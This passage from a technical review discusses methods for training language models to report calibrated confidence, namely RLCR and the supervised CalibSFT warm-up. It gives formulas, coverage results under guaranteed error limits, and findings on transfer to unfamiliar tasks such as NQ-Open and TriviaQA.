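RLCR rewards discrimination, yet Luo and colleagues' model learned little of it. Wang and colleagues offer an explanation. Before this training, the three models they examined gave a confidence below 0.5 to fewer than 5% of their answers, and their confidence clustered at the same few high values whether the answer was right or wrong. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model according to the rewards for what it writes, so the model learns little about confidence values it almost never gives.

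They make this precise by treating the choice of a confidence value as a choice among fixed options. If the model writes value $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, the average reward $J$ changes with that value's raw score $\eta_i$ as

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i}=\pi_i\,(u_i-J)$$

where $u_i$ is the expected reward for writing value $i$. A model that writes 0.30 once in a thousand answers gets only a tiny push toward it, even when 0.30 would be the best choice. It can lower its calibration error more easily by shifting between the values it already uses. (Liu and Wang met a related problem with CURE, when rewarding accuracy and calibration together pushed most confidences above 0.9.)

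During RLCR training of Qwen3-8B, calibration error fell but AUROC did not rise. In the final tests, however, the RLCR model's average AUROC on mathematics was 0.824, compared with 0.719 for the original model. The difference may arise because training kept only questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, which makes telling right answers from wrong ones harder than on an ordinary mix of easy and hard questions.

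Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised training before the reinforcement learning. The original model answers each training question 50 times. If a share $q$ of those answers is right, each answer gets the confidence target

$$c^*=0.5\,q+0.5\,y$$

On a question that the model solves 60% of the time, right answers get a confidence target of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.3. This separates right answers from wrong ones while keeping the average target at 0.6, the model's accuracy on the question. Because 61% of the raw targets were exactly 0 or 1, the researchers drew equal numbers of examples for each target value. The model learns the confidence targets from all the answers but imitates the reasoning only from the right ones.

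Starting reinforcement learning from CalibSFT improved average AUROC and expected calibration error (ECE) for all five methods tested, on both mathematics and unfamiliar tasks. For RLCR on unfamiliar tasks, AUROC rose only from 0.694 to 0.713, while ECE fell from 0.312 to 0.182.

### Coverage with a guaranteed error limit

The improvement looks much larger when the system must guarantee an error limit. Wang and colleagues split each group of questions in half. They used one half to choose a threshold, with the same corrected Clopper–Pearson bound that Shen used, and the other half to measure coverage, the percentage of answers kept. The table shows the coverage.

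| Method | Mathematics, 10% limit | With CalibSFT | Unfamiliar tasks, 20% limit | With CalibSFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 31.4 | 62.6 | 0 | 20.3 |
| ReDoubt | 28.8 | 66.1 | 0 | 18.0 |
| CoCA | 0 | 52.3 | 0 | 20.5 |
| DCPO | 1.6 | 33.3 | 0 | 22.8 |
| C3RL | 0 | 49.2 | 0 | 16.8 |
| Perfect ranking | 82.0 | | 54.5 | |

On unfamiliar tasks with a 20% error limit, none of the five methods could certify any answers without CalibSFT. With it, they certified between 16.8% and 22.8% of answers, less than half of what perfect ranking would allow.

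Bunching of confidence values probably explains why a small rise in AUROC made such a difference. If a large group of answers ties at the highest confidence and more than 20% of them are wrong, no threshold can meet the 20% error limit. On the unfamiliar tasks, RLCR's confidences were about as varied as if it had used seven values equally often. The equivalent number for CalibSFT was 73, which let the system keep a smaller and more reliable group of answers.

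### Whether trained confidence survives a change of task

The certified results don't show that a threshold chosen on mathematics will work on other tasks. Wang and colleagues tested tasks outside the model's training, but they chose the thresholds using labelled questions from those same tasks. Luo and colleagues likewise chose their medical threshold using medical questions.

On unfamiliar tasks, a model's confidence values can become more accurate even as they get worse at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. CalibSFT without reinforcement learning made the model less overconfident, cutting calibration error (ECE) from 0.469 to 0.255, but AUROC fell from 0.657 to 0.612, so the model was worse at picking out its errors. RLCR improved both measures on average, but its stated confidence still exceeded its accuracy by 52 percentage points on NQ-Open, a set of questions from web searches.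 Adding CalibSFT lowered the calibration error on NQ-Open, but only to 0.31. A user who took either model's percentages literally there would accept far more wrong answers than expected.

A stricter test changes the task but does not adjust the model's confidence to match. Terven and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA using a rescaled version of Kalai and colleagues' rule, with the threshold stated in the prompt. Four variants of this training gave no consistent improvement, much like Wu and colleagues' first attempt, though each run used only 504 questions. A separate selector worked better. It was a second copy of the model with a small set of trainable weights, trained on 8,000 labelled answers to predict whether an answer was right.

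Averaged over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, the selector answered 30.9% of new TriviaQA questions, compared with 20.2% for calibrated P(True). Its answers were also wrong less often (14.5% versus 23.0%). On NQ-Open, with the TriviaQA calibration unchanged, the selector again scored better than P(True), but both scored worse than a system that declined every question.
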